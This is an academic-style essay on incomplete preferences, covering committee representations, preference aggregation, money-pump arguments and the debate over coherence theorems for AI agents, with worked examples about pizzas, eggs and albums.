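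p ≽ q if and only if E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U,

where E_p[u] is the expected value of u under lottery p. The continuity condition is that a weak preference which holds all along a converging series of lotteries also holds at the limit. Strict preference then requires that no utility in the set falls and at least one rises, which is the unanimity rule applied to expected values.

Suppose a gamble gives the pizza committee both toppings with probability t and plain otherwise. The agent will swap pepperoni for the gamble if t is at least 2/3, when the pepperoni member stops objecting. It will swap the gamble for pepperoni if t is at most 1/3, when the mushroom member stops objecting. Between these values, it keeps whichever option it has. A von Neumann–Morgenstern agent would have a single switching point, so the width of this interval measures how far the members disagree about pepperoni.

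### The cone of preferred directions

Leonetti's proof represents preferences geometrically, as the original proof did. A lottery is a list of probabilities, so p − q is the change in probabilities when the agent moves from q to p.

1. Only this change matters. Suppose p − q = p′ − q′ and p ≽ q. By Independence, an even mixture of p and q′ is at least as good as an even mixture of q and q′. But the first mixture is also an even mixture of q and p′, because the changes are equal. So removing q from both sides gives p′ ≽ q′.
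2. Its size doesn't matter either. Mixing p and q with the same third lottery shrinks the change without altering its direction, and Independence keeps the preference the same.
3. By transitivity, combining two acceptable changes gives another acceptable change. The acceptable directions therefore form a convex cone, and continuity ensures that the cone includes its boundary.
4. A closed convex cone is exactly the region that lies on the right side of a set of flat boundaries through its tip. Each boundary corresponds to a list of numbers, one per outcome, and being on its right side means that the expected value of those numbers doesn't fall. These lists are the utility functions.

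If the agent's preferences are complete, at least one of any two opposite directions must be acceptable. Unless the agent is indifferent between everything, the cone of acceptable directions then fills half the space and has one boundary, so there is one utility function.

Suppose a committee of two members has a menu of plain, pepperoni and mushroom. A change adds a to the chance of pepperoni and b to the chance of mushroom, and subtracts a + b from the chance of plain. The pepperoni member's expected utility rises by 2a + b and the mushroom member's by a + 2b, so the cone is the wedge of pairs (a, b) for which neither amount is negative.

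| Change in chance of pepperoni | Change in chance of mushroom | Pepperoni member gains | Mushroom member gains | Committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 points | none | 0.20 | 0.10 | Accepts |
| +10 points | −10 points | 0.10 | −0.10 | Declines |
| −10 points | +15 points | −0.05 | 0.20 | Declines |
| −10 points | +20 points | 0 | 0.30 | Accepts |

The fourth change lies on one edge of the wedge, where the pepperoni member breaks even.

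We can learn more about the members from these edges than from swaps of sure pizzas. By the theorem, the set of utilities is unique up to changing the scales and adding or removing weighted sums of the members' utilities (and their limits). Here, this means the two members' utilities are unique up to scale. The rival committees that Petersen and Wentworth proposed for the AI system with a shutdown button agree about every sure outcome but must disagree about some lotteries.

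The committee may have to be much larger than when outcomes are certain. With four certain outcomes, it never needs more than two members. Over lotteries on four outcomes, the cone can be round, and then no finite committee reproduces it. Leonetti proves that with infinitely many outcomes, the theorem still holds for lotteries with finitely many prizes if all the outcomes can be put in one list, but fails for some preferences if they can't.

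### Members who disagree about the facts

These members agree about the probabilities but differ in their tastes. Bewley's model can be read as the opposite case, in which the members share one utility function and each holds a different belief from the model's set of probability distributions. *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (2018) notes that if preferences are complete, this set contains only one distribution.

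For example, suppose two business partners care only about money, and an investment gains $100 if a bill passes and loses $60 if it doesn't. One partner thinks the bill has a 30 percent chance of passing, so he expects to lose $12. The other thinks it has a 60 percent chance, so he expects to gain $36. Together they decline both the investment and the opposite bet, which loses $100 if the bill passes and gains $60 if it doesn't. Yet they have no gaps between amounts of money, or between gambles on a coin they both know to be fair.

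Rudloff and Ulus (2020), in *Certainty Equivalent and Utility Indifference Pricing for Incomplete Preferences*, separate these two sources of gaps and allow both at once. An observer can tell the sources apart by offering lotteries with known probabilities, where only differences in taste leave gaps. Nielsen and Rigotti found in this way that beliefs didn't explain all of their participants' gaps.

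When committee members differ in both beliefs and tastes, it may no longer be possible to separate each member's beliefs from their tastes. Nau, in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, shows that dropping completeness from the standard axioms gives a set of state-dependent utilities, at least one of which is an ordinary pair of a probability and a utility. A state-dependent utility lets the value of a prize vary with the circumstances in which the agent gets it. Doubling the value of every prize on rainy days has the same effect on choices as doubling the odds of rain, so choices can't separate the two. Nau needs a stronger axiom to make every member an ordinary pair.

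José Heleno Faro's looser version of Bewley's model gives some beliefs less influence than others. According to *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025), its preferences are transitive only when it reduces to Bewley's model. Transitivity can fail because an agent that overlooks a small expected loss under an implausible belief can overlook another at the next step, and the combined loss may be too large to overlook.

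### The hidden prizes

A committee that compares gambles by its members' expected utilities can prefer one gamble to another even though it won't prefer the prize it gets to the one it gives up. For example, a fair coin decides which of two closed boxes holds the Fabergé egg and which holds the wedding album, and someone then adds a dollar to the left box. The committee prefers the left box, but however the coin landed, it won't prefer the contents of that box to the contents of the other.

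| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left box | Egg + $1 | Album + $1 |
| Right box | Album | Egg |

One committee member values the egg at 10 and the album at 0, the other values the egg at 0 and the album at 10, and both value the dollar at 1. Before the boxes are opened, each member expects 6 from the left box and 5 from the right, so the committee prefers the left. If the boxes are opened and the coin landed heads, the left box is worth 11 to the first member and 1 to the second, while the right is worth 0 to the first and 10 to the second, so the second member vetoes swapping right for left. If the coin landed tails, the first member vetoes the swap. The committee therefore prefers the left box even though it knows it would not prefer it after looking inside.

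Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that a rational agent with such gaps must choose the left box. They rely on stochastic dominance, the principle that one gamble is better than another if it gives the same chances of better outcomes. Their opponents accept statewise maximality, the principle that if it is rational not to prefer the first gamble's prize to the second's in any state, then it is rational not to prefer the first gamble. Miriam Schoenfield and, separately, Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield defended versions of this principle in 2014.

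One reason to side with the opponents is that the agent knows its better-informed self would have no preference for the left box, and it seems reasonable to defer to someone who shares your tastes and knows more. Francis and Gustafsson reply that such deference fails in simpler cases. Suppose one gamble gives you sugar in your drink if a coin lands heads, and another gives you sugar if it lands tails. You know you won't be indifferent between them once the coin has landed, but you should be indifferent now. Someone who could bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet knows that one of the bets will turn out better than not betting, but may still be right not to bet.

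Another reason is that only final outcomes matter, and choosing the left box never gets the agent a final outcome it prefers. This would suggest ignoring every state in which there is no preference between the prizes. But ignoring those states leads to a cycle:

| Gamble | Red ball | White ball | Blue ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | Egg + $1 | Album | Egg |
| G₂ | Egg | Egg + $1 | Album |
| G₃ | Album | Egg | Egg + $1 |

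G₁ beats G₂ on red, G₂ beats G₃ on white and G₃ beats G₁ on blue. Every other comparison is between the egg, with or without the dollar, and the album. Francis and Gustafsson prefer to look at the reasons behind the agent's preferences. In their version, the prizes are a career as a lawyer, which pays better, and a career as a poet, which is more fulfilling. Both gambles offer the same chances of fulfilment, and the extra dollar makes one better financially.

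The positive argument assumes transitivity and the sure-thing principle, which allows an agent to ignore any state where two gambles give the same prize. It also assumes that if one prize is at least as good as another in every respect, the agent doesn't care which side of a fair coin gives which prize. It doesn't use committees or numbers. The example now has three equally likely balls and a third prize, such as a brick, that is worse than both the egg and the album in every way.

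| Gamble | Red ball | White ball | Blue ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| H₁ | Egg | Album | Brick |
| H₂ | Brick | Album | Egg |
| H₃ | Album | Brick | Egg |
| H₄ | Album | Egg | Brick |

Each gamble differs from the next only by swapping the brick with a plainly better prize, so the agent is indifferent at every step and, by transitivity, between H₁ and H₄. Both give the brick on blue. If we ignore blue, the agent must be indifferent between getting the egg on red and the album on white, and getting the album on red and the egg on white. So it shouldn't matter which side of the coin puts the egg in the right box. If we swap the right box's prizes, the left box has the same prize as the right box plus a dollar on both heads and tails.

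An opponent has to reject one of these assumptions, and each seems more secure than statewise maximality. Refusing the dollar seems even worse when the choice is repeated. Suppose the same coin toss determines the contents of a second pair of boxes, but with the egg and the album swapped. However the coin lands, taking both left boxes gives an egg, an album and $2, while taking both right boxes gives only an egg and an album. An agent that considers each pair separately and takes the right box both times is therefore certain to end up with $2 less than if it had taken the left boxes.

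### When no outcome is preferred

The case against the committee is stronger when it prefers a gamble to what the agent has, but the agent doesn't rank any of the gamble's outcomes against what she has. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, considers a shopper with no settled exchange rate between apples and oranges. She won't swap two oranges for four apples, or two apples for four oranges. A coin toss between these swaps gives her one more apple and one more orange on average, so a committee with one member who counts apples and another who counts oranges accepts it. Lederman objects that the shopper will get only one of the outcomes, and prefers neither to what she has.

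Lederman proposes an axiom called Negative Dominance, under which one lottery is better than another only if some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. The hidden prizes don't violate the axiom, because the egg with a dollar is better than the egg. Lederman also shows that it is compatible with stochastic dominance. But Negative Dominance conflicts with Independence, even for a shopper who uses averages only when a gamble affects one kind of fruit. In the following proof, (4, −2) means four more apples and two fewer oranges.

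1. A toss between (4, 0) and (−4, 0) is as good as no change, and so is a toss between (0, 4) and (0, −4). By Independence, an equal chance of all four is as good as no change.
2. Improve (−4, 0) to (−4, 4) and (0, −4) to (4, −4). The lottery is now better than no change.
3. It now consists of two pairs. In the first, (0, 4) and (−4, 4), only the apples vary, and they average −2. In the second, (4, 0) and (4, −4), only the oranges vary, and they average −2. By Independence, the lottery is as good as a toss between (−2, 4) and (4, −2).
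4. So that toss is better than no change, although neither outcome is. This contradicts Negative Dominance.

Lederman keeps Negative Dominance and shows that a theory with a weaker form of Independence is consistent. Francis and Gustafsson use a similar case to argue against Negative Dominance. In their case, one job pays $160,000 with 35 days of holiday. The alternative is a coin toss between a job that pays $100,000 with 55 days and one that pays $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values pay and holiday linearly could sensibly prefer the first job to the toss without preferring it to either of the jobs the toss could give them.

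This seems right for someone who values each good linearly. Lederman's reasoning still has some force for a single gamble with indivisible prizes, but it has less when there are many gambles. After a hundred independent tosses, the shopper would have about a 99.9 percent chance of having more of both fruits.

A real committee could behave either way, depending on when it votes. The apple and orange members both approve the toss if they vote before it, but one of them always vetoes the result if the committee must ratify it afterwards. A model of such a system therefore has to specify when the vote happens as well as the members' utilities.

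### When a committee acts as one maximiser

A committee with gaps is not a single expected utility maximiser, but the same geometry shows which maximiser could replace it. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi assumed that every member of a group satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, that the group does too, and that the group respects unanimous judgements. He proved that the group must then maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities:

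W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ.

None of the weights is negative if the group prefers whatever every member prefers. All can be positive if the group also prefers any lottery that benefits some members and harms none.

To respect unanimity, the replacement must accept every change in the committee's cone. The replacement's own cone fills half the space, so its boundary cannot cut through the committee's cone. For the three pizzas, suppose the replacement values moving a point of probability from plain to pepperoni at α and from plain to mushroom at β. It must accept the two changes on the edges of the wedge, which give up one point of either topping for two of the other, so 2β ≥ α and 2α ≥ β. Its values are then a weighted sum of the members' gains, with nonnegative weights w₁ = (2α − β)/3 and w₂ = (2β − α)/3. If α is 5 and β is 4, the weights are 2 and 1.

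Harsanyi's theorem doesn't choose the weights, and multiplying one member's utilities by ten while dividing its weight by ten leaves the group's utilities unchanged. The theorem also doesn't show that the group's preferences should be complete. If they can have gaps, the same argument shows that every utility in the group's set is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. A group of two might consider only weights between 40 and 60 percent for each member, and have fewer gaps than the unanimity rule would leave. In *Aggregating sets of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities*, Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2010) study the more general problem in which the members also have sets of utilities.

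Weighted sums also appear when a committee picks one plan from a menu that includes coin tosses, fair or biased, between its options. Each plan can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are the members' expected utilities. The coin tosses fill in the straight lines between these points, so the set of points is convex. At any undominated point, a straight boundary touches the set without cutting through it, and the slope of that boundary gives the members' weights. Rudloff and Ulus use a general form of this result to compute prices for investors with incomplete preferences.

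Suppose pepperoni is worth 10 to the first member and 0 to the second, mushroom is worth 0 to the first and 10 to the second, and half-and-half is worth 4 to each. One member would veto any swap between these pizzas. But a coin toss between pepperoni and mushroom is worth 5 to each member, so both prefer it to half-and-half, and no weights would make half-and-half the best choice. If half-and-half were worth 6 to each, equal weights would select it.

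Evren proves that, for preferences that meet a somewhat different continuity condition, every undominated lottery on such a menu maximises some utility in the set. Any one careful choice by the committee can therefore look like a single maximiser's. To act as one maximiser across all its choices, the committee needs to use the same weights each time. The result doesn't establish whether its members would agree to that, perhaps through randomised contracts.

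### Different beliefs shift the weights

Harsanyi's result depends on shared probabilities. If members 1 and 2 assign state s the probabilities P₁(s) and P₂(s), a weighted sum of their expected utilities gives their utility functions the weights w₁P₁(s) and w₂P₂(s) in that state. When their probabilities differ, the ratio of these weights varies from state to state. The sum then can't be reproduced by one set of probabilities and one utility function that is the same in every state, unless one member's weight is zero or the members' utility functions are the same up to scale.

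For example, two people are planning Sunday's dinner. One assigns utility 10 to pepperoni and 0 to mushroom, and thinks the chance of rain on Saturday is 80 percent. The other assigns 10 to mushroom and 0 to pepperoni, and thinks the chance is 40 percent. Tossing a fair coin to choose the pizza gives each an expected utility of 5. If they instead order pepperoni when Saturday is wet and mushroom when it is dry, the first expects 8 and the second expects 6. Both prefer this plan to the coin toss, though neither cares about the weather. A single maximiser who cared only about pizza would order its favourite whatever the weather.

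In 2017 the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell extended this to a system that makes a series of decisions for two people with different beliefs. An efficient plan, meaning one that no other plan improves for one person without harming the other, has to maximise a weighted sum of their expected utilities from the start. After the system has made observations h, each person's weight is

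wᵢ × Pᵢ(h),

the original weight times the probability that this person had given to what the system then saw. The weight therefore shifts towards the person whose predictions succeed. Starting from equal weights, three wet days give 0.8³ = 0.512 for the pepperoni lover and 0.4³ = 0.064 for the mushroom lover, a ratio of 8 to 1. Each further wet day doubles the ratio, and each dry day divides it by three.

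In effect, they have bet influence over later decisions. Both expect to gain, because each gives up influence in circumstances that seem unlikely to them. After three wet days the mushroom lover would like to go back to equal weights, so the plan works only if the system still follows it. If they disagree only because they have different information, sharing it may also remove the reason for the bet.

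A market can produce the same shift through wealth. Suppose two equally rich traders with logarithmic utility have these beliefs about rain, so each divides his wealth between bets on wet and dry weather in proportion to his probabilities. A bet that pays $1 if it rains initially costs 60 cents, the average of their probabilities. The ratio of their wealth is 2 to 1 after one wet day and 8 to 1 after three wet days.

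One may doubt whether a group should respect agreement of this kind, since the two people agree about the plan only because they disagree about the weather. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) describes an alternative, proposed by Danan and others, that merges tastes but not beliefs. The group has one utility function, a weighted sum as in Harsanyi's theorem, and a set of probabilities that contains each member's belief and all averages of those beliefs. With equal weights, the group values both pizzas at 5, so letting the weather decide is no better than tossing a coin. The group therefore no longer favours a plan whose appeal depends on its members' disagreement, even though both of them prefer it.

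### Wentworth's conjecture

In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth conjectured that a committee of Bayesian utility maximisers can represent any system that is efficient under uncertainty, even if the system's choices depend on its history. Each member has a utility function and probabilities that it updates on evidence.

Much of this was already known for a single choice. If the probabilities are given and the system's preferences satisfy transitivity, Independence and continuity, a theorem by Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok shows that a committee of expected-utility maximisers can represent those preferences. Bewley's theorem gives a committee when only beliefs are unsettled. When both beliefs and utilities are unsettled, Nau's work shows that the members need not be ordinary Bayesian maximisers unless a further axiom is added.

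But these theorems start from axioms about preferences, whereas Wentworth wants to start from the fact that nobody can exploit the system. Lederman's shopper has transitive preferences that violate Independence. To rule her out, the conjecture needs an argument that she loses something by violating it, and a definition of "loses" that covers plans that are good before a coin lands and unwelcome afterwards.

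The rule that fills gaps can also cause reversals over time, even if no member changes its mind. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* discusses an example based on Daniel Ellsberg's urns. In the standard urn, 30 balls are red and 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A cautious agent that judges bets by their worst case prefers winning on black or yellow, where the chance is known to be 60 in 90, to winning on red or yellow, where it could be as low as 30 in 90.

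Now someone draws a ball and announces that it isn't yellow. The choice is then between red and black, and in the worst case there are no black balls, so the agent switches to red. A committee member who is sure how many balls are black would never switch, because black is the better choice both before and after the announcement if there are more than 30 black balls, and the worse choice if there are fewer. The agent switches because it uses the worst case to settle the members' disagreement.

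These theorems do not address hidden state. Critch and Russell's result shows how past observations must affect a committee's later choices, given its members' beliefs and utilities. The conjecture requires the reverse inference, from behaviour to committee. If a system orders pepperoni after wet days and mushroom after dry ones, it could be two people settling a bet about the weather, or one person whose preference depends on the weather. Proving the conjecture would therefore require recovering the members' beliefs from the system's choices, as well as their utilities and the hidden state.

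## Whether an agent with unranked options can avoid losses

The committee theorems show how to describe an agent that leaves some options unranked, but not whether such an agent does well by its own preferences. Wentworth's conjecture is about systems that nobody can exploit. If leaving any options unranked exposed an agent to losses, those systems would rank all their options and wouldn't need a committee to represent them.

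### A pump that crosses a gap

Suppose an agent holds the Fabergé egg, A. A− is the egg with a dollar less, A+ is the egg with a dollar more, and B is the wedding album. The agent prefers A+ to A and A to A−, but has a gap between B and each of the other three.

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for preferences like these in 1997, and Gustafsson develops it in *Money-Pump Arguments*. The agent knows that two offers are coming:

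1. Swap A for B. If the agent declines, the trading ends.
2. If it accepted, swap B for A−.

The agent's preferences permit both swaps, because it doesn't prefer A to B or B to A−. If it makes both, it has paid a dollar for an egg it already had. But its preferences don't require either swap, so this is a non-forcing pump. The pump also works poorly for the seller, who may trade the album for the egg and never get the dollar.

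In the mirror case, the second offer is to swap B for A+. An agent that makes both swaps gains a dollar. A committee that by default keeps what it holds will miss this gain. Looking ahead doesn't help, because the committee can foresee that it would keep B, so the first offer is just a swap of A for B, which it declines. Looking ahead would have been enough for the pizza agent that missed its favourite pizza, because it preferred the last pizza to the one in between.

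### Rules for choosing between unranked options

An agent that picks freely between unranked options can do badly in both cases. If it tosses a fair coin at each offer, it ends up with A− in the pump a quarter of the time. In the mirror case it keeps A half the time, although it could have had A+.

A committee can avoid the pump and still collect the gain if its members vote on whole plans. They all prefer A+ to A, so they all approve a plan to trade twice. But the plan works only if no member can veto the second swap, because the member who prefers the album would want to veto it at that point.

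Thornley proposes that an agent should never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. In the pump, an agent that swaps A for B has turned down A, so the rule forbids it from later taking A−. In the mirror case, the rule taken literally lets the agent keep A, because it hasn't turned anything down yet. To exclude A, the agent has to apply the rule to plans as well, so that keeping A counts as turning down the plan that leads to A+.

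Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, builds on a rule of Bradley's that rejects an option if the agent prefers something else to it or to anything linked to it by ties. Petersen applies Bradley's rule to plans that specify what the agent will do at every later choice. The agent keeps the plans that Bradley's rule currently accepts. If only some of these were also acceptable at the start, it drops the rest.

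In the pump, A and B are acceptable at the start, but A− isn't, because A is better. After the first swap, A is no longer available, so both B and A− are acceptable under Bradley's rule. Of these two, only B was acceptable at the start, so the agent keeps B. In the mirror case, A is unacceptable at the start because A+ is better. The agent must therefore make the first swap, after which it may keep B or take A+.

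| Rule | Possible results in the pump | Possible results in the mirror case |
|---|---|---|
| Pick freely | A, B or A− | A, B or A+ |
| Keep what you hold, voting on each swap | A | A |
| Keep what you hold, voting on whole plans | A | A+ |
| Thornley's rule, applied to plans | A or B | B or A+ |
| Dynamic Strong Maximality | A or B | B or A+ |

The dominated results are A− in the pump and A in the mirror case. The last three rules avoid both.

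If the agent can always keep what it holds, it needs memory but no foresight to avoid losses by following Thornley's rule. Suppose its strict preferences are transitive and it has turned down nothing better than its current holding. If it is now offered something it prefers to that holding, nothing it turned down can be better than the offer, because by transitivity that option would also be better than the current holding. The rule therefore never blocks an improvement, and the agent can always obey it by declining all other offers. The agent still needs foresight to collect gains like A+.

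Sometimes an agent can't keep what it has and must choose between two new options. Thornley proves that even then his rule never makes the agent act against a strict preference, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what choices are coming, and it can predict what it will do. Suppose the agent turned down X and must now choose Y or Z. The rule could make it act against a strict preference only if it prefers Y to Z but the rule excludes Y because X ≻ Y. By transitivity, X ≻ Z as well. Both remaining options are then worse than X, so an agent that looked ahead would have taken X.

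One reader tried to build a money pump for an agent that prefers a to b and b to c but leaves a and c unranked. The agent first chooses between a and c. If it picks c, it will pay a cent to swap c for b and another to swap b for a, when it could have had a for free. Thornley replied that an agent with foresight would see that picking c leads to getting a and losing two cents, so it would pick a.

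### A pump that forces the agent to pay

Gustafsson agrees that a careful agent escapes Chang's pump, but he thinks it should do so by declining the first swap. His argument runs as follows:

1. It is irrational to end up with A− when A was free. If the agent's preferences are rational, at least one of its two choices must therefore be irrational.
2. Taking A− at the second offer isn't irrational, because A is no longer available and the agent doesn't prefer B to A−.
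3. So if the agent takes A−, its mistake was the first swap.
4. Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent will in fact do later. The first swap is therefore a mistake even if the agent would have kept B.

The agent should therefore take precautions. If going on might lead to something worse than what it can have now, and can't lead to anything better, it should stop. Gustafsson turns this caution into a forcing pump. The agent holds the egg and knows that four offers are coming, each of which ends the trading if it accepts:

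1. Pay $1 and keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

If the agent declines all four offers, it keeps the egg for free. At the fourth offer, it might keep the egg or pay a dollar for the album, because it doesn't rank these options. Declining the third offer therefore risks paying a dollar for the album and can't lead to anything it prefers to the free album, so it would accept the third. At the second offer, it might then choose either the egg minus $2 or the free album. Declining the first offer therefore risks losing $2 and can't lead to anything it prefers to the egg minus $1, so it accepts the first offer and pays the dollar.

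The agent pays only to protect itself from its own later choices, and an agent that follows Thornley's rule doesn't need this protection. Under this rule, it can't pay $2 for the egg after refusing to pay $1, or pay $1 for the album after refusing it for free. It therefore ends up with the egg or the album and pays nothing. An agent that keeps what it holds by default declines all four offers and also pays nothing.

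Gustafsson replies that a rational agent should consider only the options still open. Once the agent has given up A, the fact that it could have kept A gives it no reason to choose B over A−. He makes similar objections to resolute choice. He argues that it is irrational to act against one's preferences to follow a plan, and that needing to change one's preferences to escape a pump suggests the original preferences were at fault.

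These objections are weaker against an agent with gaps than against one with cyclic preferences. A resolute agent with cyclic preferences must at some point refuse something it prefers. Thornley points out that an agent with gaps needs its plan only as a tiebreaker. When it keeps B because it gave up A earlier, it isn't refusing anything it likes better. Gustafsson can still say that the past gives the agent no reason to keep B. But its preferences give it no reason to take A− either, and a harmless habit of consistency is enough to avoid losing the dollar.

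Such a habit has drawbacks. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) notes that a resolute agent's choice can depend on parts of the decision tree that the agent can no longer reach. Dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of the tree and treats each remaining branch separately, is then at best an auxiliary tool. The agent also has to remember its plan, or what it has turned down.

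### Petersen's guarantees

Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if no forcing pump works on it, and opportunistic if no non-forcing pump does. His theorems cover finite decision trees and agents with stable, Suzumura consistent preferences, which need not be complete or transitive. The guarantees depend on how the agent plans.

| Way of planning | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| Treats each choice as the last, using Bradley's rule | No forcing pump works when outcomes are certain |
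| Picks an acceptable plan at each choice, without predicting whether it will stick to it | With Petersen's rule, it never ends with a dominated result; this extends to chance events whose probabilities don't depend on its later plans |
| Reasons backward from its later choices | With Petersen's rule, what it does remains acceptable by its original standards, even if probabilities depend on its later plans |
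| Adopts an acceptable plan and sticks to it | It never follows a plan that was dominated at the start |

The first guarantee holds because every trade in a forcing pump must be a strict improvement, and an agent whose preferences contain no cycles can't lose through a series of such trades.

The second guarantee holds when outcomes are certain. As the agent moves through the tree, some plans become unavailable. Removing them can't make an acceptable plan unacceptable under Bradley's rule, so the plan the agent is following stays acceptable. A previously unacceptable plan may pass Bradley's test once other plans are gone, as A− did, but Petersen's rule excludes it because the agent's current plan was acceptable from the start.

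When there are chance events, a committee helps to show why the guarantee holds. Each member values a plan by averaging over what might happen. Suppose every member would prefer to change the plan after rain. If the change doesn't affect the chance of rain or what the agent does in dry weather, making it in advance would have improved the whole plan for every member, so the original plan was dominated. This argument fails if the change affects the chance of rain.

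Backward induction can handle that problem. An example is a version of Newcomb's problem, in which someone predicts the agent's later choice and fills a box with money accordingly. When several later choices are acceptable, the agent solves the problem once for each and compares the results, a method Rabinowicz introduced in 1995. Petersen shows that Bradley's rule alone doesn't always prevent dominated results here, because each comparison involves only the options at one point in the tree.

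These theorems use the agent's preferences over lotteries to assess a plan, a standard some critics think is too lenient. In Thornley's example, a person scores careers for love and money, and gives love a weight between 0.4 and 0.6 and money the rest. Accountancy scores 0 for love and 10 for money, accountancy with a raise scores 0 and 11, and music scores 10 and 0. A gamble with a 10 percent chance of accountancy with the raise and a 90 percent chance of music averages 9 for love and 1.1 for money.

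If love has a weight of 0.6, the gamble scores 5.84 and accountancy scores 4. If the weight is 0.4, the gamble scores 4.26 and accountancy scores 6. The person therefore doesn't rank the gamble against accountancy, even though each possible outcome of the gamble is either better than accountancy or unranked against it. One reader argued that this makes accountancy a dominated choice. Thornley replied that that standard of dominance leads to a cycle: B beats a gamble between B− and A+, which beats A, which beats a gamble between A− and B+, which beats B. That is a good reason to reject the standard.

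### Whether there are coherence theorems

Discussions of advanced AI often appeal to "coherence theorems", which are supposed to show that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless its choices maximise expected utility. Thornley examined the results that people cite and concluded that none of them shows this.

| Result | What it establishes | Why it isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms have an expected-utility representation | They aren't about dominated strategies |
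| Dutch book arguments | Beliefs that break the rules of probability expose an agent to bets that together lose money for certain | They constrain beliefs, not preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | It concerns only beliefs |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probabilities, all of them positive | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

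The complete class theorem comes closest, because it is about dominated policies. But its proof needs a number for how well each policy does in each possible situation. A policy's numbers are the coordinates of a point, and a flat boundary between the available policies and the better ones gives the probabilities of the situations. If the agent leaves some options unranked, no single set of numbers represents its preferences, so the proof doesn't apply.

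The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that money pumps can supply the missing assumptions. An agent with cyclic preferences will pay to go round the cycle. If an agent has no preference between two options, a seller can swap them in whichever direction helps complete a pump, and the agent has no reason to object. He claimed that adding these two arguments to the complete class theorem gives a coherence theorem.

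Thornley answered that the first argument establishes only acyclicity, not transitivity, and that his rule defeats the second. An agent that doesn't prefer the egg to the album isn't committed to accepting every swap someone proposes. Yudkowsky's seller needs an agent that will swap one unranked option for another whenever asked and doesn't remember what it gave up. One could probably prove a theorem about such agents, but it wouldn't apply to agents with a sensible rule for choosing between unranked options.

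Yudkowsky then asked for an example of a powerful agent that isn't an expected utility maximiser and isn't dominated. He said that an agent without preferences would be like a rock, which nobody can exploit because it doesn't want anything. Thornley replied that a rock can count as indifferent between all options, which would make its preferences complete. He instead proposed an arbitrarily powerful agent that prefers A to A− and has a gap between B and each of them. This example meets the logical challenge but doesn't show how such an agent would act in a rich environment, which seems to be what Yudkowsky wanted to know.

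Another reader objected that Thornley had only moved the difficulty, since an agent with gaps in its preferences avoids dominated strategies by knowing what trades are coming, predicting its own choices and following a special rule. Thornley agreed. He also accepted that someone trying to build the most powerful agent possible might well end up with something close to an expected utility maximiser. He mainly wanted to reject the argument that a powerful agent which isn't a maximiser will probably become one to avoid dominated strategies.

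A further objection is that one could usually build an agent without preference gaps that is about as capable as an agent with them, and often simpler. That may be true, and it matters for predicting which agents training will produce, but it doesn't show that gaps cause losses.

### Whether the gap is still there

After swapping A for B, an agent that follows Thornley's rule always chooses B over A−. An observer who hadn't seen the swap would think the agent preferred B to A−. Readers of Thornley's essay asked how this differs from changing the agent's preferences so that it ranks B above A−.

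The answer depends on what a preference is. Lederman cites work by Michael Mandler that distinguishes psychological preferences from preferences revealed by choices. One would naturally expect gaps only in the psychological kind. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) discusses a common defence of completeness, that people do make choices in the end. It objects that people recognise indecision in themselves, so a theory of their tastes should allow for it.

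The statistician Leonard Savage worked with the relation "is not preferred to". This relation is automatically complete, because an agent can't strictly prefer each of two options to the other. But it doesn't give the agent a utility function, because B would need the same utility as both A and A+, even though the agent prefers A+ to A.

Thornley suggests that preferring x to y could require taking opportunities to make x more likely and y less likely, as well as reliably choosing x. Gustafsson defines a preference as a disposition to rank the options mentally if one compared them. Under this definition, a rule about past options can settle a choice without changing the mental ranking, so the options remain unranked. His view of preferences therefore fits Petersen's conclusion, although he rejects the kind of rule Petersen uses.

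Thornley's stricter definition doesn't always preserve the gap. Suppose one committee member values the egg at 10 and the album at 0, the other does the reverse, and both value a dollar at 1. After giving up A, the agent must choose between two lotteries over A− and B.

| Plan | First member's expected utility | Second member's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Keep A | 10 | 0 |
| 90% A−, 10% B | 8.1 | 0.1 |
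| 10% A−, 90% B | 0.9 | 8.9 |
| 8/9 chance of keeping A, otherwise 10% A− and 90% B | 8.99 | 0.99 |

If the agent can't randomise at the start, none of the first three plans dominates another, so it may take either lottery. If it can randomise, the plan in the last row dominates the lottery that gives A− with 90 percent probability, so an agent that has given up A must choose the lottery with the higher chance of B. In this tree, it behaves as if it preferred B to A−, even by the test of shifting probabilities.

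Wentworth argues that observed behaviour is what counts. As he understands Petersen's rule, the agent picks one of several acceptable plans at the start, then acts as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. On this view, the rule closes all the gaps in the agent's preferences at once instead of preventing them from closing.

Petersen replies that this confuses what an agent is permitted to choose with what it actually chooses, a distinction he takes from Bradley. He compares the agent to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up. But it could just as well have gone to the water, and it may do that if it's offered the same choice tomorrow.

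A longer example shows the mistake an observer would make by assuming that the agent ranks the unranked options. The agent first picks A or B+, where B+ is the album plus a dollar. It then picks A+ or B, and keeps both picks.

| First pick | Second pick | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| A | A+ | Yes |
| A | B | No, because B+ and A+ together are better |
| B+ | A+ | Yes |
| B+ | B | Yes |

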